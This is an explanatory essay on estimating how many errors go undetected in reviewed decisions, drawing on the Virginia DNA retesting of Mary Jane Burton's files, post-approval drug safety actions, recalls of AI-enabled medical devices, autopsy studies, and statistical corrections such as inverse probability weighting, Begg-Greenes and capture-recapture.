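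Faster detection makes the projection too high. In the invented table, the agency might have made 25 detectable errors each year while its inspectors got quicker, finding 40% of them within a year for 2023, 48% for 2024 and 56% for 2025. This would produce the same first-year counts of 10, 12 and 14. The second-year counts also fit, at 20 and 24 of the 25 errors. The table is therefore equally consistent with worsening decisions and improving inspection, and only outside information about the inspectors can show which occurred. Slower detection makes the projection too low. If staff cuts had reduced the 2025 count from 14 to seven, the projection would have fallen to 17.5 and the agency would have seemed to be improving.

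The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* works through such a case, in which a new computer system helped the insurer XYZ settle claims faster. Of the claims reported in the first year, XYZ closed 15% for 2002 accidents and 27% for 2008 accidents. Applying the chain ladder to the textbook's closed claim counts gives a forecast that XYZ will eventually close about 2,100 claims from 2008. But customers had reported only 1,036, and applying the same method to reported claims gives a forecast of about 1,200 in total. The conflict between these forecasts reveals the change in speed. Researchers who study wrongful convictions have no second count that would reveal a similar mistake.

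A scandal can also distort the figures by prompting officials to review cases of every age at once. Of the 105 drug-crime exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations recorded for 2022, 99 came from Cook County, Illinois, according to Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities*. Suppose a scandal in 2026 had uncovered five extra errors from each year in the invented table, raising the latest totals to 30, 29 and 19. The factors would rise to about 2.23 and 1.5, and the projection for 2025 would rise from 35 to 63. The 15 extra discoveries would add 47 errors to the forecast across the three years, because the calculation assumes that later years will bring similar bursts of discoveries. An analyst who knows about the scandal can leave those 15 out of the calculation and then add them to the result.

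Changes in the decisions themselves are the hardest to allow for. If courts begin to rely on a new kind of forensic evidence whose flaws take a decade to emerge, early error counts will be low, and correction factors based on older cases will not raise them enough. Marais and Grove separate adjustments that past data can test from those that anticipate a future unlike the past. Analysts have to rely on judgement alone for the second kind.

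### Safety problems found after a drug's approval

Withdrawing a drug doesn't undo the harm it has already done to patients. Regulators also publish dated records of the problems they find, so drug approvals are a good place to measure how long problems take to detect.

A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, summarised in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. The researchers counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and public safety communications. By February 2017, 123 such events had affected 71 of the drugs, or 32.0%. Follow-up ranged from six to 16 years, depending on when a drug was approved. The estimated share of drugs affected within ten years of approval was 30.8%. The median time from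 approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, so a review of approvals from the previous two or three years would have missed most of the problems.

Few of these events show that the approval was an error. A new boxed warning means the agency had missed or underestimated a serious risk, but the drug may still do more good than harm. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so at most 1.4% of the drugs were withdrawn. The error rate found so far is therefore near 1% if an error means approving a drug that didn't belong on the market, and near a third if it means failing to understand the drug's risks.

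A more recent count covers cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early, indirect evidence of benefit. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions for 36 of the 52 drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 (69.2%). The study also counted ordinary new warnings, which affected 33 of the drugs, so the higher rate doesn't mean that approvals have become twice as unreliable. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

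The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, about half of what Downing and colleagues found. Part of the difference may be truncation, since observation ended in April 2025 and a drug approved in 2020 could not contribute a lag much longer than five years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of six years from the first reported reaction to withdrawal for all the drugs, but three years for those launched after 1960. Regulators may have become faster, but truncation may also have shortened the later figure, because the list includes only drugs already withdrawn. Some problems take much longer. Earlier research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* estimated a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years, with only half of the new boxed warnings arriving in the first seven.

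Mooghali and colleagues also found signs that the number of safety problems found depends on how hard people look. When the FDA required further safety analyses as a condition of accelerated approval, 12 of 13 drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The researchers think active monitoring probably uncovered more harm, though the agency may have required those analyses for the drugs that worried it most.

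### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Nearly all medical devices that use AI, for instance to read scans, reached the US market through an FDA procedure that doesn't require prospective tests on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Many of the devices were new and had had little time to be recalled, so the researchers also calculated Kaplan–Meier estimates, which put the share recalled at 3.4% after one year, 6.5% after three and 8.2% after five. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

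Lee and colleagues emphasise that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same procedure. Truncation could inflate that figure, because a device cleared in 2023 cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. The survival estimates, which truncation affects less, imply that about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were first recalled in year one. So the early cluster of recalls seems real, but the comparison with other devices is less reliable if those devices had more time to accumulate late recalls.

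A recall is also an imperfect sign that the clearance was wrong. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which at least concern whether the device works. Others arose from physical hazards or from slow or lost functions. A recall may also end in a correction that leaves the device on sale, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found few formal withdrawals. The most common problem reported for the recalled devices in that study was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Such a problem could mean that the FDA cleared a device on unrepresentative tests, or that a hospital used a sound device for the wrong purpose.

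Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, or 4.8%, by the end of August 2024. The extra months in the other study seem too few to explain its 17 additional recalled devices, so the two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently. Even the detected rate, which should be simple to count, varies by about a third with the method.

Recall counts also depend on whether faults are noticed and how repairs are labeled. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Or these companies' products may be more widely used, which would give more people a chance to notice a fault. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so a company that repairs a faulty algorithm this way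 has a cleaner record than one that labels the same repair a recall.

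## What do re-examinations of old cases reveal, and which cases get re-examined?

Exonerations, drug warnings and device recalls all start with somebody noticing a problem. An audit sample, by contrast, is a set of past decisions that researchers re-examine whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. If the set is representative and the re-examination is accurate, the share of errors in it estimates the true error rate, and researchers don't have to guess the probability that a mistake is detected.

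Audit samples of criminal convictions are rare. Normally a laboratory tests old evidence only after a convicted person claims innocence, so innocent people who don't ask never enter the data. When the US Department of Justice paid two states to run DNA tests on old evidence, Arizona followed the usual practice of testing at prisoners' request. Virginia set out to test the evidence from every homicide or sexual assault conviction for which it still had biological material.

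### The swabs in Mary Jane Burton's files

Virginia could re-examine its old cases because Mary Jane Burton, who worked at the state crime laboratory in the 1970s and 1980s, kept samples of the evidence in her files. She was a serologist, an analyst of blood and other body fluids, and she attached swab heads and clippings of stained cloth to her paper worksheets. Colleagues recalled that she showed them to juries when she testified. Virginia destroyed almost all other forensic evidence from those years under its normal policy. The laboratory found the clippings in 2001, when a prisoner's petition led it to look in his file. Tests on samples from a few of her files cleared several people, and the governor then ordered a review of all the others.

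Laboratory staff searched more than 534,000 files, according to Roman, Walsh and colleagues (2012) in *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction*. About 3,000 cases had surviving evidence, 2,100 of those had a known suspect, and 740 had led to a felony conviction. Restricting the set to homicides and sexual assaults left 634 cases with 715 convictions. Most came from Burton's files, and a few came from the files of serologists she had trained. The original tests had mostly determined blood type, which many people share (45% have type O). A private laboratory retested the evidence for DNA profiles, which can exclude a person far more reliably.

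The researchers sorted the results into four groups. In some convictions the DNA pointed to the convicted person, and in others it gave no usable answer. The other two groups were exclusions of the convicted person that would support a claim of innocence and exclusions that would not. Another man's semen on a swab from a rape victim usually supports such a claim, while an unknown person's DNA on a knife may not, because it could be the victim's own. Only exclusions that would support a claim of innocence count here as exonerating results, and these are distinct from official exonerations.

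Tests on homicides without a sexual assault gave a usable result in 8% of convictions, compared with 54% when there had been a sexual assault, mainly because hospitals collect swabs from rape victims. Roman and colleagues therefore focused on the sexual assaults. They found 33 exonerating results, which is 8% of all 422 sexual assault convictions or 15% of the 227 with a usable result. They declined to estimate where the true rate lay between those two figures.

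The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, cites it to support the common view that fewer than 5% of convictions are wrongful, and mentions the much higher rate for sexual assaults in a note. The study's closest figure is 5.3%, from 38 exonerating results among all 715 convictions. This figure counts the 465 convictions without a usable answer as if DNA had confirmed them.

Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) re-examined the same convictions in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, using records from Virginia's courthouses. After some corrections to the data, 430 convictions involved a sexual assault. Of these, 231 had a usable DNA result, which was exonerating in 29 (12.6%). Weighting to allow for the convictions without a usable result reduced the estimate to 11.6%.

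### Weighting for the missing results

Inverse probability weighting uses each case with a result to represent similar cases without one. Each case's weight is one divided by the chance that a case of its kind produces a result.

| | Convictions | Usable result | Exonerating | Share of usable results | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 200 | 150 | 24 | 16% | 1.33 |
| Older | 200 | 50 | 4 | 8% | 4 |
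| Total | 400 | 200 | 28 | 14% | |

Three-quarters of the newer cases produced a result, so each result counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33 cases. Only a quarter of the older cases produced one, so each of those results counts as four cases.

(24 × 1.33 + 4 × 4) / 400 = 48 / 400 = 12%

The unweighted 14% is too high because newer cases make up three-quarters of the results but only half of the convictions. A similar pattern appeared in Virginia, where DNA from newer cases was more likely to give a usable answer. In the model that Roman and colleagues fitted, newer cases also had a higher chance of an exonerating answer, at 32% for cases 24 to 29 years old compared with 7% for those 35 to 39 years old.

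The method assumes that, within each group, cases with and without a result are equally likely to be errors. If only 2% of the 150 unresolved older convictions in the table were wrong, instead of 8%, the overall rate would be under 10%, and no one could tell from the data.

In 2012, Roman and colleagues decided against weighting and advised others not to fill in the missing outcomes. Their models explained very little of why some tests succeeded and others failed, and they thought that only full court records might make a convincing adjustment possible. Walsh and colleagues later collected such records but weighted only by the age of the case and the type of offence. Both were already known in 2012, so the new records did not help resolve the earlier objection.

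The assumption is also doubtful because the two weighting variables don't account for how the laboratory got DNA samples from the convicted people. In 127 of the 465 unresolved convictions, it had no such sample to compare with the evidence. If the old file didn't contain one, the sample had to come from Virginia's DNA databank or from the person voluntarily. An innocent man has more reason to volunteer than a guilty one, which would raise the share of exonerating results. But an innocent man who served his sentence and stayed out of trouble afterwards may not be in the databank, which would lower that share.

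### What the 12.6% includes

Five of the 29 exonerating results did not come from the main testing programme. They were exonerations from earlier tests on Burton's files, which Walsh and colleagues added because the convictions would otherwise have qualified for the study. If all five are among the 231, leaving them out gives:

(29 − 5) / (231 − 5) = 24 / 226 = 10.6%

Leaving them out isn't clearly better, though. If nobody had tested those files early, the main programme would have reached them and presumably got the same results. Dropping them removes known errors but keeps the sound convictions. Including them would inflate the rate only if the early tests had also confirmed convictions now missing from the data, and Walsh and colleagues found no sign of that. So the five can account for at most two percentage points.

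The court records made a bigger difference. Walsh and colleagues report moving 14 convictions out of the exonerating group and none into it, although their table shows the group shrinking by 12, from 43 to 31. In one of these cases, the laboratory file showed only that the DNA excluded a man convicted of rape. The court file added that his codefendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both of them took part, that the man himself had confessed to attempted rape, and that a urologist thought he might have been impotent at the time.

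Many of the remaining 31 convictions were never checked as thoroughly. For 11 of them, the court records contained relevant information and the researchers still considered the result exonerating. Another five were the added exonerations. For the other 15, the file was missing or contained nothing useful. Where relevant information existed, the researchers removed more than half of the convictions from the group because of it. If such information would also have removed half of those 15, and all of them were sexual assaults, the 12.6% would fall to about 9%.

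Crimes with several attackers are another likely source of false alarms. In the 2012 model, the chance of an exonerating result was 11% if one person had been convicted of the crime, 33% for two and 79% for three. A likely explanation is that one attacker left the only usable DNA, which then excluded the others. It is hard to believe that men convicted in threes are innocent seven times as often as men convicted alone. In a 1977 case, a woman reported two attackers but identified two men only after hypnosis. The DNA matched one of them and excluded the other, who may have been innocent or may have been there and left no trace.

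Walsh and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound because some of the 29 could be rightful convictions. That is reasonable for the convictions with a usable result, but the rate among the 199 without one could be higher or lower.

The data also cover a narrow range of cases. The 2017 data had usable results for only 20 homicides without a sexual assault, too few to estimate a rate for murder. In the 2012 data, 88% of the sexual assaults for which the relationship was known involved a stranger, and Roman and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might contain too many of these. A victim can pick the wrong man out of a line-up when her attacker was a stranger, but this rarely happens when she knows him, so the rate could be much lower for other rapes.

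Walsh and colleagues compared 1985 felony dismissal rates in 43 states to see whether the result might apply outside Virginia. Virginia courts dismissed 33% of cases, against an average of 16%, but they did not find the difference statistically significant. Even if the rates had been identical, we could infer little from them about how many of the remaining defendants were innocent.

### Was it a fair sample of Virginia's convictions?

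Walsh and colleagues call the sample "nearly unbiased" because the laboratory assigned cases to serologists at random. The evidence for this comes from interviews decades later, in which supervisors told Roman and colleagues that no examiner routinely got the hardest or easiest cases. Written records can't confirm or refute this. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *SAC Review Committee Presentation* lists Burton's personnel file, any complaints about her and the central laboratory's serology logbook among the records the department no longer has.

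Those records became important in 2023, when the journalist Tessa Kramer questioned Burton's work in the podcast *Admissible: Shreds of Evidence*. The department asked a scientific committee to look into the allegations, which Amy Jenkins, a lawyer for the department, summarises in a presentation (Jenkins, in *MJB Cases*). Prosecutors allegedly lost one homicide case because Burton hadn't checked whether the blood was human. In a 1976 rape case, a blood-typing result had changed in the logbook and report. In a homicide the same year, she had reported a blood type that does not exist. The committee was mainly concerned about her work in the cases of Winston Scott and Marvin Grimm, both since exonerated, and recommended notifying everyone affected.

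If the allegations are true, random assignment is not enough. It makes the cases each serologist receives comparable, but the study sampled convictions, which came after the serologist's report. Suppose a careful and a careless serologist each handle 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 are innocent, and courts convict 800 of the guilty in both sets. Courts also convict 40 of the innocent in the careful serologist's cases, so 4.8% of those convictions are wrong, and 80 in the careless serologist's cases, which raises the rate to 9.1%. An estimate of Virginia's error rate based on the careless serologist's files would be nearly double one based on the careful serologist's.

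Some evidence indicates how large this effect could be. Jenkins counts 13 exonerations from the DNA programme, at least nine of them in cases where Burton had done some of the analysis. Innocence organisations list false or misleading forensic evidence as a contributing factor in three. As a rough test, if Burton's mistakes were responsible for a third of the 29 exonerating results, or about ten, the rate without those convictions would be 19 out of 221, or 8.6%.

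The 2012 study also offers modest evidence in Burton's favour. If she had been inventing matches, convictions with a reported blood-type match should have been more likely to turn out wrong, and Roman and colleagues found no such association. But they had so few exonerating results that they could have missed one, and a serologist can also contribute to a wrongful conviction by failing to report that a suspect does not match.

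Another laboratory produced the DNA results, so her typing errors can't have affected them directly, but the results do depend on her having attached the right swab to the right file. A mix-up would most often put a stranger's DNA in the file and make a guilty man look innocent. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it is more of a concern when an analyst's records contain unexplained changes.

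### The Virginia reviews in 2026

The state has since been reviewing Burton's files. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Mary Jane Burton (MJB) Case File Review Status* (2026) reports that by July staff had gone through all 7,545 known cases from 1973 to 1988 and identified 5,124 named suspects. In 199 cases, they found some indication that she had testified.

The staff found 933 suspects whom an earlier index had missed, more than half of them in files originally listed as having no named suspect. The DNA programme had set aside about 900 cases with surviving evidence because they had no known suspect. If its screeners missed suspects in the same way, the sample left out some convictions that belonged in it, though there is no obvious reason why those would be wrong more or less often than the rest.

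The reviewers still don't know how many of the suspects were convicted. Until they do, nobody can calculate what share of Burton's cases ended in a wrongful conviction, or compare it with the share for other serologists.

Eight of the people convicted in her cases were executed between 1986 and 1998. The state confirmed their names in the summer, according to WVTF's *Landmark DNA case is among Virginia executions being examined in review* (2026). The DNA results so far, given in Jenkins's presentation, exclude none of the men. Tests could not exclude Syvasky Poyner, Timothy Spencer or Kenneth Wilson. Alton Waye's case produced a match to an immediate family member, and Edward Fitzgerald's produced no profile other than the victim's. Walter Correll's and Earl Clanton's cases had no DNA testing under the programme. In the case of Michael Smith, who had confessed, the laboratory found a profile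 that it can't interpret without a sample of his DNA.

In September the Crime Commission appointed a seven-member panel, including prosecutors, defence lawyers, a retired judge and an independent serologist, to decide whether Burton engaged in a pattern of misconduct and how accurate her work was. According to WVTF's *Virginia State Crime Commission appoints panel to review Mary Jane Burton cases* (2026), the panel will not rule on anyone's innocence, which is a matter for the courts. Some of the records it needs are lost or destroyed. The study's rate will be easier to apply to convictions that relied on other serologists if the panel concludes that Burton's errors were isolated. If it finds a pattern of misconduct, the rate may describe only her cases.

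### Autopsies and the deaths doctors choose to check

Burton kept her swabs for reasons unrelated to whether a suspect was guilty. Hospital autopsies are closer to the usual situation, in which somebody chooses which cases to check. An autopsy can show that a patient died of something the doctors never diagnosed. But doctors are more likely to ask for one when a death puzzles them, and the family can usually refuse. The error rate among autopsied patients therefore differs from the rate among all who died. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias, and it arises when the cases checked against the truth differ from the unchecked ones.

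Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2003), in *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*, used 53 series of autopsies spanning 40 years to estimate how often autopsies find diagnostic errors. They distinguished major errors, in which doctors had missed a principal disease or the main cause of death, from the more serious class I errors, which had probably affected the outcome. In the median series, autopsies found a major error in 23.5% of the patients examined and a class I error in 9.0%. The rate of major errors ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% across the series.

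Hospitals that autopsied more of their dead found errors in a smaller share of autopsies, as expected if doctors start with cases where they suspect an error. Researchers used this pattern to predict the share of autopsies that would reveal errors at a modern American hospital, depending on its autopsy rate.

| Share of deaths autopsied | Major errors among autopsied patients | Class I errors among autopsied patients |
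|---|---|---|
| 5% (roughly the US average at the time) | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 8.4% | 4.1% |

These predictions also show how well doctors choose which deaths to examine. Out of 1,000 deaths, a hospital with a 5% autopsy rate would examine 50 and find about 12 major errors. If 8.4% of all 1,000 deaths involved a major error, there would be 84 such deaths, leaving 72 among the 950 unexamined deaths, or 7.6%. Doctors' suspicions are therefore informative, since the deaths they chose would be about three times as likely to involve a major error as the others, but the autopsies would find only about one in seven of the major errors.

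The 8.4% figure is an extrapolation, since almost no hospital autopsies everyone who dies. It is also based on comparisons between hospitals. If hospitals that perform many autopsies are also better at diagnosis, perhaps because their doctors learn from the results, their error rates are low partly because of that skill, and 8.4% is too low for an ordinary hospital.

Falling autopsy rates can also hide improvement. After adjusting for autopsy rate, country and patient mix, Shojania and colleagues found that major errors fell by about 19% per decade and class I errors by about 33%. A hospital that got better at diagnosis while doing fewer autopsies might have seen no change in its raw figures.

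Later work has the same problem. *Diagnostic Errors in the Intensive Care Unit* (Bradford Winters and colleagues, 2012) combined 31 studies covering 5,863 autopsies of intensive care patients. It found at least one missed diagnosis in 28% of the patients and a class I error in 8%. In the median study, 43% of deaths were autopsied, far more than in an ordinary hospital, but most were still unchecked.

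### Correcting for what the doctor knew

If a hospital records what led doctors to request an autopsy, it can correct its estimated error rate. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983 for studies of diagnostic tests, where patients who test positive are more likely to have the follow-up examination that reveals whether they have the disease. Here the doctor's confidence can take the place of the test result. For example, in a hospital with 1,000 deaths, doctors could record before any autopsy whether they are confident of each diagnosis.

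| | Deaths | Autopsied | Found wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 200 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Confident | 800 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 32 | 22.9% |

The Begg–Greenes correction applies each group's error rate to everyone in that group, checked or not:

200 × 30% + 800 × 5% = 60 + 40 = 100 wrong diagnoses, or 10%

The raw 22.9% was more than twice as high because the hospital autopsied half of the doubtful deaths but only one in 20 of the others. In an example this simple, the calculation gives the same answer as inverse probability weighting, which counts each autopsied doubtful death twice and each of the other autopsied deaths 20 times.

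The correction was originally meant for assessing judgement, and here it also lowers the share of their own mistakes that the doctors appear to have sensed. They had doubts about 30 of the 32 cases where errors were found (94%), but only 60 of the estimated 100 cases with errors. They were confident about the other 40, and nobody checked most of those.

Those 40 errors are extrapolated from two found at autopsy. One more error among the confident cases would have raised the overall rate from 10% to 12%. With two errors in 40 autopsies, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate in that group is 0.6% to 17%. Even if the 30% rate for doubtful cases were exactly right, the rate for all deaths could range from about 6.5% to 19.5%. Autopsying more of the doubtful deaths would do little to narrow that range.

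The correction also assumes that, among deaths with the same recorded confidence, the decision to do an autopsy is unrelated to whether the diagnosis was wrong. Doctors may unintentionally violate this assumption, for example by ticking "confident" but requesting an autopsy because of a nagging worry. The 40 confident deaths that were checked would then have a higher error rate than the 760 that were not. If only 1% of those 760 diagnoses were wrong, the overall rate would be 7%. The bias could also run the other way, for example if doctors avoid autopsies that might expose them to a lawsuit. Recording more of the reasons for the choice makes the assumption more plausible, but the data from the checked cases can't confirm it.

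### Bounds when no assumption is credible

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest error rates consistent with the data without assuming anything about the unchecked cases. The lower bound comes from counting all unchecked cases as correct, and the upper bound from counting them all as errors. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach in detail.

lower bound = errors found / all cases

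upper bound = (errors found + unchecked cases) / all cases

In the hospital example, 32 diagnoses were found to be wrong and 860 were never checked, so the true error rate is between 3.2% and 89.2%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of cases left unchecked, which here is 86%. If a hospital autopsies 5% of its dead, the bounds will be 95 percentage points apart, however carefully its pathologists work.

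Such wide bounds are justified but not very useful. A weak assumption can often narrow them. For example, an analyst might assume only that, at the same level of recorded confidence, the unexamined deaths were no more likely to involve an error than those the doctors chose to examine. The Begg–Greenes estimate is then the upper bound, which puts the rate between 3.2% and 10%. This assumption is easier to defend than assuming that errors were equally likely in both groups, though it may not hold if fear of lawsuits kept doctors from examining deaths where they suspected an error.

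The Virginia study has narrower bounds because the laboratory got a usable result for more than half of the sexual assault convictions. The table uses the researchers' reading of all 231 results and varies only the assumed error rate among the 199 convictions without a usable result.

| Assumed error rate among the 199 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% |
| 6.3% (half the rate among the 231) | 9.6% |
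| 12.6% (the same rate) | 12.6% |
| 25.1% (twice the rate) | 18.4% |
| 100% | 53.0% |

The published 11.6% corresponds to an error rate of about 10.5% among the 199. Roman and colleagues thought the unresolved convictions probably had a lower error rate than the resolved ones, but not zero. On the 2017 figures, that would put the overall rate between 6.7% and 12.6%. This range seems a better summary of the evidence than 11.6% alone.

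The 6.7% figure is a lower bound only if all 29 exonerating results are real errors. If eight of them came from group attackers who left no DNA, or from guilty men whose court files had gone missing, the figure would fall to 4.9%. Official exonerations don't show how many of the results are real errors. Even if all 13 people exonerated through the programme were among the study's 31 exonerating results, the state would have left the other 18 convictions standing, perhaps because the exonerating evidence was weak or because nobody pursued the case.

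More testing could narrow the bounds. For about half of the 465 unresolved convictions in the 2012 data, the researchers noted that the tests had produced nothing and that the evidence needed better technology. Each sexual assault conviction that a new test resolved would narrow the range by about 0.23 percentage points. In 2014 the Crime Commission recommended retesting inconclusive cases, but only if the defendant was still in prison, the file indicated semen and the evidence was likely to matter. These criteria are sensible for freeing innocent prisoners, but they could bias an estimate of the error rate, a problem that testing every file had avoided. Men still in prison decades later had mostly received the longest sentences, and their rate of innocence may differ from that of the other men convicted.

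## How can errors that no review has found be estimated?

A laboratory can retest old evidence only if someone kept it, and most crimes leave no evidence that a test could use to establish who was guilty. Researchers have still tried to estimate how many of the convictions that testing can't check are wrong. Their estimates range from about 0.03% to more than 10%, and much of the variation comes from differences in whom they studied and what they counted as an error.

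### Two searches that overlap

Suppose two teams independently search the same old decisions for mistakes. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the errors, its own 30 are 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two teams found 58 different errors (40 + 30 − 12) out of an estimated 100, so both missed about 42. This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked animals appear in the next.

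The calculation assumes that an error on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If the first team had given the second team tips and the overlap had risen to 20, the estimate would have dropped to 60, only ten more than the number already found.

The estimate will also be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, even if the teams never speak. Suppose 50 of 100 errors are easy to find and 50 are hard. The first team finds 36 easy ones and four hard ones, and the second finds 25 and five. About 18 errors will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy, and the estimate will be about 65. If there were another 100 errors that nobody could find because they left no evidence, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be about 65.

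The estimate can also be too high. If clerks overlook three of the 12 matches because of misspelt names, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Chance alone could easily change the number of matches by three.

With three or more lists, analysts can estimate some of the dependence between them. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission did this for people killed or missing in the country's internal conflict of 1980 to 2000. Its lists named about 24,000 victims, and in 2003 it estimated the total at about 69,000. The economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data in 2019 and estimated about 48,000. By either estimate, at least half of the victims were on no list, so the total is heavily affected by how analysts model the dependence between lists.

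Wrongful convictions are a poor subject for the method because the available lists are not independent. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, counted about 15 proven or alleged cases in Utah over some 30 years (Cassell, in *Jurisdiction-Specific Wrongful Conviction Rate Estimates*). The Rocky Mountain Innocence Center had proved three of them. The National Registry of Exonerations tries to record every exoneration, using public records of cases already won, so it was bound to include the Center's three. If it listed all 15, the formula would give 3 × 15 / 3 = 15, which would mean that Utah has no undiscovered wrongful convictions.

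### Asking the prisoners

Most convicted people know whether they committed the crime. Criminologists Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway surveyed nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons and estimated that 6% had been wrongfully convicted, as Penn Arts and Sciences reported in *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*. The prisoners answered anonymously, so a false claim could not help them get out. The questionnaire separated people who said they had no part in the crime from those who admitted some involvement or complained only about procedure.

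To check whether the prisoners were answering honestly, the researchers compared the group's answers about convictions and personal details with prison records. No record could confirm a claim of innocence, so they also looked for people who would deny any crime, using how many convictions each prisoner had and how many of those the prisoner accepted as correct.

Suppose that honest prisoners dispute a quarter of their convictions. Among those with four convictions, only about 0.4% would dispute all four by chance (0.25⁴). If 5% do so, nearly all of them probably always claim innocence. Unlike this example, the researchers' model let honest prisoners differ in how many convictions they disputed. In a test on 2,000 simulated prisoners, 5% of whom always claimed innocence, the model's estimate of that share was 4.4%. In the real survey, the researchers estimated that 2% of cases involved implausible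 or false claims.

This check misses prisoners who lie about only some of their convictions. A man who admits three thefts and falsely denies a rape looks like an honest prisoner with one wrongful conviction. The estimated rate of wrongful conviction was 2% for drunk driving and 40% for rape. Shame may explain part of that difference. The definition of innocence probably explains another part, because many of those convicted of rape are likely to have accepted that sex took place but denied that it was a crime. If they were right, their convictions were errors, but no DNA test could show it.

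Loeffler calls the 6% an upper bound, reasoning that inaccurate answers would make the true rate lower. If a third of the claims were false, for example, it would be 4%. But the 6% is not strictly an upper bound, since some innocent prisoners may have said they were guilty, perhaps because they had pleaded guilty and didn't trust the promise of anonymity. More than 90% of the prisoners made no claim of innocence, so if only one in 50 of them was innocent, that would add nearly two percentage points. False claims of innocence are probably still the larger problem, because guilty prisoners far outnumber innocent ones.

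Prisoners who didn't answer add more uncertainty. When the researchers assumed the worst about them, the estimate could move by eight percentage points in either direction. They thought this too pessimistic, because estimates were slightly higher in batches with better response rates. Still, only a follow-up of the people who didn't answer could rule out a shift that large.

### Comparing two groups when neither rate is known

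If errors in two groups are equally likely to be detected, the ratio of the groups' detected error rates is roughly the ratio of their true rates. Suppose officials have exonerated 1.1% of one group and 0.4% of another. The true rates are 4.4% and 1.6% if officials found a quarter of the errors in each group, or 2.2% and 0.8% if they found half. Either way, the first group's rate is 2.75 times the second's.

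Bjerk and Helland (2019), in *What Can DNA Exonerations Tell Us About Racial Differences in Wrongful Conviction*, used this idea to compare Black and white defendants. They matched DNA exonerations to prison admissions for rape and murder from 1983 to 1997, which left enough time for most such exonerations to have happened. After allowing for differences between states and years, the rate of DNA exoneration for rape was 2.74 times as high for Black prisoners as for white prisoners.

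That is also the ratio of the true error rates if innocent Black and white prisoners were equally likely to be cleared. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Chance of DNA exoneration for innocent Black prisoners, relative to innocent white prisoners | Implied ratio of wrongful conviction rates for rape |
|---|---|
| Half | 5.5 |
| Equal | 2.74 |
| 1.25 times | 2.2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 |
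| 2 times | 1.4 |
| 2.74 times | 1 |

The difference stays statistically significant until innocent Black prisoners have an advantage in detection of about 1.5 times. To reject the result, a sceptic would have to argue that their advantage was at least that large.

There is little sign that the exoneration process favoured Black prisoners. For these convictions, a DNA exoneration depended mostly on whether somebody had collected and kept the evidence, often before DNA testing existed. Bjerk and Helland would expect Black prisoners to be exonerated sooner if the process favoured them, but those exonerated of rape had waited slightly longer than white prisoners. This is a weak test, though, because it covers only people who were cleared, and a group could wait longer on average and still have more of its errors found.

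An earlier version of the study, *Using a Ratio Test to Estimate Racial Differences in Wrongful Conviction Rates* (Bjerk and Helland, 2017), put the ratio for rape at just over 1.5. It used a different method, which deliberately biased the result towards equality in states where only one group had any DNA exonerations. It also compared sentence lengths, since people serving longer sentences have more time to be cleared while still in prison. The median rape sentence was 240 months for both groups.

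The result covers only cases in which the court convicted one person for another's crime. The ratio could be different for rape convictions that were wrong because the sex was consensual. The comparison also groups all rape convictions together, whatever the circumstances. If a larger share of Black defendants were accused of attacking strangers, some of the gap would arise because strangers are harder to identify, rather than from different treatment in similar cases.

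For murder, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.75, which is statistically indistinguishable from one. Equal detection is also a less plausible assumption for murder. DNA is more likely to clear someone of a rape-murder than of a drive-by shooting, and Black and white prisoners may have been convicted of different kinds of murder. Black prisoners exonerated of murder waited over two years longer than white ones. The published version, *What Can DNA Exonerations Tell Us about Racial Differences in Wrongful-Conviction Rates?* (Bjerk and Helland, 2020), likewise draws a firm conclusion only for rape.

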